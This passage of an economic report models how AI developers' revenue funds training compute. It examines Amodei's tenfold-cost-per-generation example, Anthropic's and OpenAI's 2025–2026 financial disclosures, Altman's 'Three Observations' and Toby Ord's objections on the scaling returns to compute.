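This report also calculated budget growth at the low and high ends of these ranges. At the low end, with 2.1-fold algorithmic and 1.36-fold hardware progress a year, budgets would multiply by about 1.6 each year at ε = 0.3 and by 2.9 at ε = 0.5. At the high end, with tenfold and 1.66-fold progress, they would multiply by 3.3 and almost 17. OpenAI's revenue has roughly tripled each year, so the highest estimates of progress are hard to reconcile with an ε of 0.5, at least for that company.

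### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

The formula assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate however much compute the firm buys. Gundlach and colleagues present evidence against this. They removed individual improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older type of network, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. Even with gains reported in other papers, the total at small scale was less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

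They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, and that the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text reduced it by another factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of the benefit of both inventions came later, as developers bought more compute.

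The extrapolation is long because the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning of the LSTMs at each size could narrow the gap. They also ran no experiments on training data and left out reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of training reasoning models. The finding that the advantage grows with scale seems more reliable than the factor of 352.

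If it is right, some of the progress in g_A belongs inside the loop. Suppose each one per cent of extra training compute also makes algorithms σ per cent more efficient, and let g_A count only the progress that arrives regardless. The steady rate becomes

g = ε[g_A + (1 + σ)g_H]/(1 − ε(1 + σ))

With σ at 0.4, fourfold yearly growth in compute makes algorithms 1.74 times as efficient each year. That is about half of threefold progress on a logarithmic scale, and the remaining factor of 1.72 comes from outside the loop. At ε = 0.3, budgets grow by a factor of 1.7 a year instead of 1.8, because the firm's compute grows more slowly than fourfold and brings smaller algorithmic gains. At ε = 0.5, its compute grows faster than fourfold, and budgets grow by a factor of 5.2 a year instead of 4.1. Scale-dependent progress therefore slows budget growth in a weak loop and speeds it up in a strong one.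 It also lowers the ε at which the loop starts to accelerate from 1 to about 0.71.

Hardware matters more in this version because cheaper chips also make the algorithms perform better. If hardware progress stopped, budgets at ε = 0.3 would grow by a factor of 1.3 a year, compared with 1.6 in the original model. Gundlach and colleagues similarly warn that limits on energy or chip supply could slow algorithmic progress.

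This calculation could count the same gain twice. If ε comes from comparing models that all use today's methods, it already includes those methods' steeper returns to scale. In that case, the calculation should add only the 1.72-fold outside progress, and budgets at ε = 0.3 grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Gundlach and colleagues show that measured progress can depend heavily on the baseline. They consider a series of ever-larger "mixture of experts" transformers, in which only part of the network handles each word. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers. A forecast that combines an old estimate of algorithmic progress with a new estimate of ε may therefore be too optimistic.

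Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for why past gains favoured large scale, which is that developers expected to have more compute and so may have looked for algorithms that work well with large amounts of it. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Algorithmic progress might then slow less than the historical pattern implies. The experiments on existing methods can't settle this, since they compare algorithms that researchers developed while compute was growing rapidly.

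## Amodei's example of tenfold costs per generation

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that an AI company can lose more money every year even if each of its models makes a profit. His example goes from one generation of frontier models to the next, so it shows how much of each new generation a firm could pay for from its own revenue.

### The company's accounts and the models' accounts

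Amodei gave the example on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023. In 2024 that model earns $200 million, and the company spends $1 billion training the next one. In 2025 the second model earns $2 billion, and the company spends $10 billion on a third. Amodei said these were not Anthropic's real numbers. He used the same figures on John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint.

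| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result | Profit on last year's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $0.1bn | −$0.1bn | – |
| 2024 | $0.2bn | $1bn | −$0.8bn | $0.1bn |
| 2025 | $2bn | $10bn | −$8bn | $1bn |

The last two columns subtract different training costs from the same revenue. The company's result for 2025 subtracts the cost of the third model, while the profit on the second model subtracts only the cost of the second. If a model costs X and earns mX, and the next one costs gX, the model's profit is (m − 1)X and the company's is (m − g)X. If m is 2, the company would break even if each model cost twice as much as the last, but it loses money because each costs ten times as much.

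The arithmetic is right, but by the end of 2025 the company has spent $11.1 billion on training, and 90 per cent of that went into a model that has not yet earned anything. The first two models made a combined profit of $1.1 billion. If the third brings in less than $8.9 billion in revenue, the company will have lost money on the three models combined.

In early 2026 Amodei restated the example to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. This time a $1 billion model earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run for customers, leaving a profit of $2 billion after training. The next model again costs $10 billion. Patel objected that a leading company has to train the next model, or it would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins. Amodei agreed. The next model is therefore partly a cost of staying in business for such a company,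 and the profit on the current one overstates what its owners could take out.

### Who pays for a tenfold step

In the 2025 version, the company has $2 billion in revenue to put towards the next model's $10 billion training cost, so investors have to supply at least 80 per cent. In the 2026 version, the model earns $3 billion after serving costs, so investors have to supply at least 70 per cent. Salaries and sales costs would raise both shares. With revenue alone, the company in the 2025 version could only double its training budget each generation, and would need more than three generations to increase it tenfold.

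A tenfold rise in cost also brings a tenfold rise in revenue in this example, which makes ε equal to one. That is a separate assumption from the return of twice the cost. The return determines how much of a step the company can afford now, and ε determines whether it can afford more or less of the next one. Suppose that investors keep every step at ten, and that the first model earns twice its cost as before:

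| Cost of model | Revenue at ε = 0.8 | Outside share of next model | Revenue at ε = 1.2 | Outside share of next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1bn | $0.2bn | 80% | $0.2bn | 80% |
| $1bn | $1.3bn | 87% | $3.2bn | 68% |
| $10bn | $8.0bn | 92% | $50bn | 50% |
| $100bn | $50bn | 95% | $796bn | 20% |
| $1,000bn | $317bn | 97% | $12,600bn | none |

At ε = 1, the outside share of funding would stay at 80 per cent. At 0.8, each model earns more than the one before, but the third doesn't earn back its cost. At 1.2, the company eventually funds itself, but only after training a model that costs $1 trillion. A loop can therefore be strong enough to accelerate and still need outside money for longer than investors could afford to provide it.

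The example implies an ε of one only if nothing except spending improves the models. Each generation in Amodei's example lasts a year, and at the rates of outside progress used earlier, a fixed budget buys 4.11 times as much effective compute each year as the year before. Ten times the budget would buy 41 times as much, so a tenfold rise in revenue would imply an ε of about 0.62 (log 10/log 41). The company could keep growing tenfold each year with an ε well below one, as long as algorithms and chips kept improving and investors kept funding it.

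Amodei also argued to Patel that a company has little reason to raise training's share of its compute from 50 to 70 per cent, because 1.4 times as much training compute makes only a slightly better model. This fits an ε of 0.62 better than an ε of one. At 0.62, the extra compute would bring 1.23 times the revenue, compared with 1.4 times at one, where returns would not diminish.

### The generation-by-generation rule

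Now suppose that investors don't hold the step at ten but add a fixed number of dollars, possibly zero, to each dollar of revenue. If Bₙ is the cost of training generation n, and outside progress is absent, the next budget is

Bₙ₊₁ = q × Bₙ^ε

where q is a constant that covers both the return and the investors' contribution. Dividing this by the same equation for the previous generation removes q:

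Bₙ₊₁/Bₙ = (Bₙ/Bₙ₋₁)^ε

The logarithm of each step is ε times the logarithm of the last. From a first step of 10, the budget grows as follows:

| Step | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 6.3 | 10 | 15.8 |
| Third | 4.4 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Fourth | 3.3 | 10 | 53.5 |
| All later steps combined | 112 | no limit | no limit |

At ε = 0.8, the budget grows by 1 power of ten in the first step, 0.8 in the second, 0.64 in the third and so on. These steps add up to 5, so the budget never grows more than 100,000-fold. Without investors, the budget of Amodei's company would first double instead of growing tenfold, and it would never grow more than 32-fold (2^5) in total. Investors who add four dollars to every dollar of revenue greatly raise this limit, but unlike steady outside progress, they don't stop the steps from shrinking.

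At ε = 1.2, a company that starts by doubling its budget from its own revenue first increases it more than tenfold at the eighth generation. Until then, it would look much slower than a company with generous investors and a weaker loop.

If each generation takes a fixed time, the budget stays finite at every date, as it does with yearly reinvestment in the simplest model. With ε at 1.2 and a first step of 10, five steps multiply the budget about 28 million times, which is absurdly large but still finite. The budget would diverge by a finite date only if generations shortened fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a limited period. If the first took a year and each later one took half as long as the last, all of them would fit into two years. However, larger data centres take longer to build, which tends to lengthen generations. At ε = 0.8, shorter generations would only bring the company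 to its limit sooner.

### Two ways the example can end

Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes at length from Amodei's Cheeky Pint interview, in which he described two ways the growth in training costs could end. In one, costs rise until models can't get any larger, and the company becomes very profitable. If the $10 billion model earned $20 billion and its successor also cost $10 billion, the company would make $10 billion a year.

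Amodei told Patel that he expected costs to level off because computing power was growing threefold a year, while even an economy transformed by AI might grow by only 10 to 20 per cent. At some point companies would be unable to fund further increases. They would keep improving their algorithms but spend about the same on each new model as on the last.

In the other scenario, the models stop improving, and the company takes a one-time loss on its latest model and returns to its earlier size. If the $10 billion model earned only $2 billion, as its predecessor did, the loss would be $8 billion, about seven times the combined profit on the first two models. In July 2025 Amodei estimated a 20 or 25 per cent chance that models would stop improving within two years, though Epoch AI's index was still rising in September 2026.

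Growth stops in both endings. In the first, ε can stay at one until the company reaches the largest model it can build or pay for, and investors recover their money. In the second, ε falls to about zero just after the company has made its largest investment. The failure is more gradual when ε = 0.8, as in the figures above. Models keep improving and revenue keeps rising, but returns fall below cost.

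### How fast training costs have grown

The tenfold figure comes mainly from Amodei. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he recalled forecasting that the scaling trends would continue as training costs rose to $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, he said he expected models in 2025 to cost several billion dollars, and perhaps $10 billion.

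Measured spending has grown more slowly than tenfold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson calculated that investment grew 3.57-fold a year, which means a tenfold rise takes about 22 months. Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed an S-1 to sell shares on an American exchange. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the filing that compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 and $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a tenfold rise takes about 17 months.

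If this bill did not fall in early 2026, it came to less than $8 billion for all of 2025 (this report's arithmetic), and no single Anthropic model can have cost $10 billion in compute that year. A tenfold rise per generation is plausible if a generation takes a year and a half or more. A longer generation also makes the next model easier to fund, because a model that earned twice its cost in a year would earn three times its cost in 18 months, enough to cover 30 per cent of the next model's cost.

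### Is the return constant?

Dubach points out that the example depends on customers valuing each improvement enough to keep the return at twice the cost. This is demanding because revenue has to rise tenfold every generation. The condition could also fail if a cheap open model caught up within six months and shortened the time the company can charge high prices.

Amodei is optimistic because he thinks businesses value intelligence more than consumers do. In the July 2025 interview, he imagined a model that improves from undergraduate to graduate level in biochemistry. He said that perhaps 1 per cent of consumers would care, but a drug company might pay ten times as much. By this reasoning, ε depends on who the customers are as well as on how good the model is.

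Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives Anthropic's yearly results from the filing. They are set beside the example here, with the example's 2026 figures extended by one generation:

| Year | Revenue, example | Revenue, Anthropic | Loss, example | Operating loss, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.2bn | $0.39bn | $0.8bn | $2.98bn |
| 2025 | $2bn | $4.59bn | $8bn | $8.06bn |
| 2026 | $20bn | $16.29bn (first half) | $80bn | $0.69bn (first half) |

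The example nearly matched Anthropic's loss for 2025 but was far off after that. Anthropic's revenue did grow more than tenfold in 2025, but its costs grew only about fourfold. Revenue covered 11 per cent of operating costs in 2024, 36 per cent in 2025 and 96 per cent in the first half of 2026 (this report's arithmetic). According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026.

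The $80 billion in the table is unrelated to the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 in the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Most of that loss, $72.4 billion, is an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes and similar instruments that investors can exchange for shares, and the charge reflects their increase in value as the company's valuation rose.

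A return per model is harder to calculate, because Anthropic sells several models at once and runs its compute as one shared pool. If research compute pays off after a year, the $1.20 billion spent on it in the first half of 2025 led to $13.9 billion of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, a return of more than eleven times. If it pays off immediately, that revenue came from the $5.93 billion spent in the same half-year, a return of 2.3 times. The assumed delay affects the estimate more than almost anything else because spending grew about fivefold in a year. Both returns are this report's rough calculations and leave out researchers' pay.

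Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute, including compute for serving customers, rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This is poor evidence that ε exceeds one, because Anthropic had bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and demand then outran it. Amodei had told Patel that AI companies make profits when they underestimate demand and losses when they overestimate it. Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 140 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to about 45 per cent in the third, according to earlier reports cited by Hindustan Times.

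### Serving costs and failed runs

The 2025 version of Amodei's example leaves out the cost of running models for customers, which took 88 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of that year. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train and earned $2 billion would leave only $0.24 billion towards its training cost. A year later, running models for customers took 15 per cent of revenue, less than the 25 per cent Amodei assumed in 2026, and the same model would leave $1.7 billion.

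This improvement raised the money left from each dollar of revenue after serving costs about sevenfold, from 12 to 85 cents. Another sevenfold increase is impossible, because even free serving would raise the 85 cents only to a dollar. Fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude have also grown, and after these fees and marketing, the company kept 66 cents.

Neither version includes failed training runs. If only half of training spending led to a model that customers would buy, a return of 2 on each successful model would fall to 1 overall, and the company would only break even. With the 2026 figures, which leave a return of 3 after serving costs, it could break even if a third of its training spending led to such models. Anthropic doesn't disclose in its filing how much it spent on failed runs.

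If serving costs and failures take a constant share of the money, they lower the return but do not change ε. If larger runs failed more often, ε would fall too, and the effect would be largest in the later steps.

### What outside capital has paid for so far

Anthropic has used little of the money it raised. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The $10 billion difference is close to the $8.9 billion that Amodei's imaginary company loses by the end of 2025.

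Tom's Hardware counts roughly $800 billion in Anthropic deals for chips and computing capacity, and estimates that the five largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver. That is nearly six times what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, at an annual rate. Its second-quarter revenue, about $46 billion at an annual rate, would cover at most 45 per cent of that cost. This is better than the 20 per cent in Amodei's example, but revenue would still have to more than double to pay for these five deals alone.

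Investors can fund the gap in ways that don't appear in the total Anthropic has raised. Hindustan Times describes deals in which a separate company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion. Amazon and Google have together invested about $41 billion and also sell Anthropic computing power, so some of their investment comes back to them as payment. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees.

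In Amodei's example, the company knows that each model will earn twice its cost, but a real company has to order compute before it knows what customers will spend. He told Patel that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it could justify buying $1 trillion of compute a year from the end of 2027, but that it would go bankrupt if revenue then reached only $800 billion. He therefore buys less than the trend would justify, which makes each increase in compute smaller even if the average return is high. Flexible contracts reduce this risk. Anthropic can leave its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but its largest commitments to Google, Amazon and Broadcom have no such exit.

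## Altman's three observations, OpenAI's figures and Ord's objections

Amodei's example assumes that a model costing ten times as much to train earns ten times as much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives a reason to expect such returns in *Three Observations* (2025), where he argues that the value of AI rises so steeply with its intelligence that investment can keep growing exponentially. About a year later, OpenAI published figures in which revenue rose almost exactly in step with compute. Toby Ord, who had already described the returns to compute as poor, doubts that compute caused the rise in revenue.

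### Altman's claims

Altman's first observation is a form of log-linear scaling. He writes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. He adds that the gains have been predictable over many orders of magnitude and seem to continue however much a developer spends.

His second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. His example is the price per token (a word or part of a word), which he says fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Spread over a year and a half, that is a fall of nearly thirtyfold a year.

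Altman's economic argument depends on his third observation, that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature." He therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

Altman offers no measurements for his third claim, that value grows super-exponentially with ability. His main illustration is a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years of experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days. He then asks the reader to imagine a million such agents, in every field of knowledge work. This shows how large the total value could be, but not that each further step in ability multiplies value by more than the last step did, as the claim requires. A million equally able agents would normally be worth no more than a million times as much as one, and running them takes about a million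 times the compute.

### The claims in the loop equation

The difference between exponential and super-exponential value is easiest to see with invented numbers. Here each tenfold rise in compute adds ten points of capability, and ε is the loop strength over each step:

| Training compute | Capability | Exponential revenue | ε | Super-exponential revenue | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
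| 10 | 110 | 3 | 0.48 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 120 | 9 | 0.48 | 4.5 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 27 | 0.48 | 27 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 140 | 81 | 0.48 | 324 | 1.08 |

Altman's essay assumes more than its conclusion needs, because exponential revenue is enough if algorithms and chips keep improving. If outside progress multiplies effective compute 4.11-fold a year, as before, a loop with ε at 0.48 sustains budget growth of about 3.6-fold a year. Without outside progress, revenue would have to rise tenfold at every step, which is still exponential growth. Super-exponential revenue eventually takes ε above one, and the loop then accelerates.

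Super-exponential value doesn't guarantee the conclusion either. After two steps, revenue in the super-exponential case is only 4.5, half as much as in the exponential case. A company that has to fund its next model this year depends on how steeply revenue is rising now. If the curve is too shallow at first, investors may give up before it steepens.

The falling cost of use affects the loop less directly. Cheaper serving leaves more of each dollar for training, but as seen in Anthropic's accounts, that gain runs out once serving takes only a small part of revenue. Any lasting benefit must come from greater use. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, appeals to the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes more uses worthwhile and so increases consumption. But consumption can rise while revenue falls. If the price drops tenfold, customers have to use more than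 ten times as much before the seller earns more.

Some data suggest that they might. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that token use on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, rose 15-fold in a year. If the average token had become ten times cheaper, spending would have risen by half. The real increase was probably larger, because customers also move to newer, more expensive models.

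### Value to society and revenue

Altman writes about socioeconomic value, whereas revenue funds the loop. This difference doesn't affect ε if a developer always captures the same share of the value its models create. But if its share falls by 0.5 per cent whenever value rises by one per cent, revenue grows only as the square root of value. A tenfold rise in compute that made AI 16 times as valuable would then bring in four times the revenue. The elasticity would be 1.2 for value and 0.6 for revenue, so the developer's loop would be self-limiting even though society would get increasing returns to compute.

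Altman's second observation is a reason to expect the developer's share of the value to fall. Suppose a model does a job worth $100 to a customer and the developer charges $10. If the price of that level of ability falls tenfold a year, the customer pays $1 a year later and 10 cents the year after, and keeps almost all of the $100 in value. To hold its revenue steady, the developer must sell ten times as many of these jobs every year or offer something better.

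*Three Observations* also compares AI to the transistor. Altman says that people don't think much about transistor companies and that the gains from transistors are very widely distributed. If AI follows the same path, his claim about value could be correct and developers could still have too little money for the next model.

### OpenAI's compute and revenue

OpenAI's own figures are the main evidence that revenue has kept up. The table adds an estimate of the computing power behind them, in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and the figures so far for 2026:

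| End of year | Capacity | H100 equivalents | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 0.1 million | $2bn |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 0.4 million | $6bn |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | over $20bn |
| 2026 | 5–6 GW (forecast) | about 7 million (forecast) | almost $50bn (September) |

From 2023 to 2025 revenue rose tenfold and capacity 9.5-fold, so the apparent elasticity of revenue with respect to capacity is log 10/log 9.5, or 1.02. The early figures are so small that rounding alone makes this uncertain. The reported 0.2 gigawatts could be between 0.15 and 0.25, and the $2 billion between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion, which allows elasticities from about 0.8 to 1.3.

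The H100 estimates come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). New chips do more computation per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold while its power capacity grew 9.5-fold. Measured against computing power, the elasticity falls to 0.81. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute grew about 150-fold over the two years, and the elasticity is 0.46 (this report's arithmetic). Whether the revenue record fits a loop with constant returns or one with returns well below constant depends on what counts as compute.

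These figures all combine training and inference compute, so they give the right elasticity for training only if training's share of the total stayed constant.

The capacity series comes from OpenAI alone, though Epoch AI reached a broadly similar estimate for 2025 by dividing the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year by plausible rental prices. The capacity and revenue figures also leave out much of OpenAI's business through Microsoft's cloud. The chips behind those sales might add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, before 2026 OpenAI counted only 20 per cent of the money from such sales as its own revenue and didn't pay for the chips.

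Annualized revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, and a fast-growing company earns much less than that over the year. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion. The graph's $20 billion must therefore be annualized year-end revenue, which means that both series refer to the same dates. Ord thought the graph compared year-end capacity with whole-year revenue, though he didn't think this mattered much.

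### The record in 2026

OpenAI first indicated to investors that its annualized revenue for September 2026 was approaching $70 billion, then told them it was almost $50 billion. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026), the gap arose mainly because the higher figure was meant to be directly comparable with that of Anthropic, which counts sales through cloud partners as revenue. The lower figure continues Friar's series.

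Even this may be generous. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that third-quarter revenue was $10 billion. An annualized $50 billion means $4.2 billion in September, which leaves an average of $2.9 billion a month for July and August. Either revenue jumped by around 40 per cent in September or the annualized figure includes something that the quarterly accounts don't.

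No measured capacity for 2026 has appeared, so the table's 5 to 6 gigawatts is a forecast by outside analysts. Epoch AI takes that forecast to mean roughly another fourfold rise in computing power. OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. But much of the capacity a company has secured hasn't been built yet, and it can't earn revenue until it is.

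If operating capacity grows at a constant rate towards 5.5 gigawatts at the end of 2026, the elasticity since the end of 2025 is about 0.7 on second-quarter revenue and 1.15 on the September figure (again this report's arithmetic). Revenue grew unevenly, by 18 per cent in the second quarter, according to ANI's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*, and by about 50 per cent in the third. The tripling of earlier years may look smooth partly because it was measured only once a year.

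OpenAI still depends heavily on investors. Its revenue equalled 38 per cent of its spending in 2025, and covered 40 per cent of adjusted operating costs in the second quarter of 2026 and 48 per cent in the third. Revenue is covering a larger share of costs, as a self-funding loop requires, but the adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion.

### Ord's scaling paradox

Ord's objection to the economics of scaling predates OpenAI's graph. In the Forethought essay, he argues that AI progress is impressive per year and disappointing per unit of resources. To show how disappointing, he turns the 2020 scaling laws round. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute a developer needs rises as the 20th power of accuracy. The training data it needs rises as the 11th power, and the number of parameters as the 13th. His powers imply the following multiples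 for a given cut in loss, where each column treats the other inputs as plentiful:

| Cut in loss | Compute | Training data | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 20% | 87 | 12 | 18 |
| 50% | about 1 million | about 2,000 | about 8,000 |
| 75% | about 1 trillion | about 4 million | about 67 million |

Halving the loss of a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $100 trillion at constant prices, about the annual output of the world economy. If compute grew fourfold each year, the rate Ord cites, reaching that loss would take ten years. If algorithmic efficiency also improved threefold each year, it would take between five and six.

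Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow polynomially and intractable if they grow exponentially. A 20th power is technically polynomial, but Ord points out that the powers in ordinary polynomial problems are rarely higher than three. He also argues that most people should count the fourfold yearly growth of computing infrastructure, though impressive, as a cost of AI.

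The arithmetic is right, but how poor the return on compute looks depends on the scale used. The loss in these laws is a logarithm. A loss of 6 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 400 equally likely next tokens, and a loss of 3 corresponds to 20. The millionfold increase in compute that halves the loss therefore also cuts this number of tokens by a factor of 20. Customers don't pay for either improvement, so these figures can't be used to determine whether the compute was worth buying.

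To get from loss to revenue, suppose revenue is proportional to accuracy raised to the power m. Since accuracy rises as the 20th root of compute, ε is m/20. An ε of 1 requires an m of 20, which means a 1 per cent gain in accuracy would raise revenue by 22 per cent. An ε of 0.3 requires an m of 6, and the same gain would raise revenue by about 6 per cent. Ord's argument establishes the exponent of 1/20, but the scaling laws don't determine m.

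Ord accepts this, and notes that if financial returns rose more than in proportion to resources, this would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. In the loop, such returns correspond to an ε above one. High entry costs and eager investors could also produce the same industry, however. Ord also thinks that early believers in scaling, including Amodei, were impressed by how much room there was to spend. A training run thousands of times larger than any before it was still affordable for a large company, and worth the cost if the result could replace much of human labour. Investors might pay for three or four tenfold increases to reach that result even if the models in between earned little. Their investment could succeed without the loop ever paying for itself.

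Altman and Ord therefore agree that compute brings poor returns in capability. Altman believes the value of capability more than makes up for this, while Ord leaves the question open.

### Revenue may determine compute

When a reader asked him about OpenAI's graph, Ord said he believed the numbers but not the causal story. Under the 2020 scaling law, tripling compute cuts the loss by only about 5 per cent, yet OpenAI's revenue tripled along with its compute. He argued that an exponent so close to one would be a fluke, because revenue depends on how compute turns into intelligence, how much customers want more of it, how fierce competition is and how many new customers are left. Developers had also moved from ever-larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning and inference, and it would be odd for the exponent to stay at one through all of that.

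Ord thinks it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. He also raises the possibility that OpenAI charges just enough for its revenue to keep pace with its investment. He doubts that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue. Friar is confident that more compute would have brought faster adoption and more revenue, but she doesn't claim the gain would have been proportional.

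The loop requires compute to raise revenue and revenue to pay for compute. Ord argues that revenue paying for compute can produce the graph even if compute does little to raise revenue, and the steady-growth formula confirms this. The formula assumes that a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on training, so budget and revenue grow equally fast whatever ε is. A graph of revenue against spending would have a slope of one even if ε were zero and revenue grew only because more people had heard of ChatGPT.

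OpenAI's graph shows power rather than spending, but the two seem to move together. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, while forecasts imply that its power capacity will grow about 2.5 to 3 times. The exponent near one therefore need not be a coincidence, because any company that keeps its compute spending roughly in line with its revenue will produce it.

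OpenAI has spent more on compute than it has earned in revenue. The $16 billion it spent in 2025 was 1.2 times that year's revenue, and $50 billion would be about 1.4 times its 2026 revenue if the last quarter matches September's pace. Investors paid the difference. But Friar writes that OpenAI commits capital in stages as it sees real demand, so revenue can still influence compute through investors' expectations of what customers will spend.

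OpenAI's long-term plans fit this account. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that the company raised its planned spending on compute by 43 per cent between February and July 2026, yet its projected cash burn fell to $278 billion. Spending more while burning less requires more income or savings elsewhere, so OpenAI presumably raised its revenue forecast too.

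### What would separate the two readings

The clearest evidence would come from a change in compute unrelated to demand. Suppose a late grid connection leaves a finished data centre idle for six months. If compute determines revenue, OpenAI's revenue should fall short of its forecast roughly in proportion to the missing capacity. If Ord is right, the shortfall should be much smaller, because the company could raise prices, limit free use or move chips from research to paying customers.

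Even a large shortfall would not measure the strength of the loop, because the missing chips might have served customers instead of training models. The timing of changes in revenue would help distinguish the two uses. Extra serving capacity can raise revenue within weeks without a new model, whereas extra training compute does not affect revenue until the next model comes out.

A surge in demand while capacity stays nearly fixed is also informative, and Anthropic had one in early 2026. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Capacity can't have kept up, because OpenAI's investor memo, as Kim describes it, put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and at only 3 to 4 by the end of 2026. In April Anthropic signed large new deals with Amazon and Google, and by late May it had agreed to rent a data centre from xAI with the equivalent of about 300,000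 H100s. Revenue jumped before these new orders, as Ord's reading predicts.

Over a longer period, Tom's Hardware finds that Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while its total spending on compute rose less than fourfold. Calculated the same way as OpenAI's, Anthropic's elasticity is about 2. Two companies that rent similar chips in the same market would hardly differ so much if compute alone determined revenue. A larger serving fleet can't explain most of the growth, because the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold. Better models are one likely cause, and training compute helped to produce them, so these figures are stronger evidence against OpenAI's simple graph than against the loop. Anthropic also says that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, which suggests that more chips would have brought in even more revenue.

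The two companies' revenues are harder to compare directly because they count cloud sales differently. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned $11.5 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion, although OpenAI had told investors in April that its larger capacity was a decisive advantage. If counting cloud sales in Anthropic's way adds 40 per cent to OpenAI's revenue, as its two September figures suggest, OpenAI earned about $9.4 billion on that basis. Anthropic probably still earned more from less compute, but by much less than reported.

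Spare capacity would provide another test. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter because demand for products such as Claude Code is close to saturation. If Anthropic's revenue levelled off while new data centres kept opening, that would show that compute does not determine revenue. If a chip shortage caused the slowdown, growth should pick up as more chips arrive.

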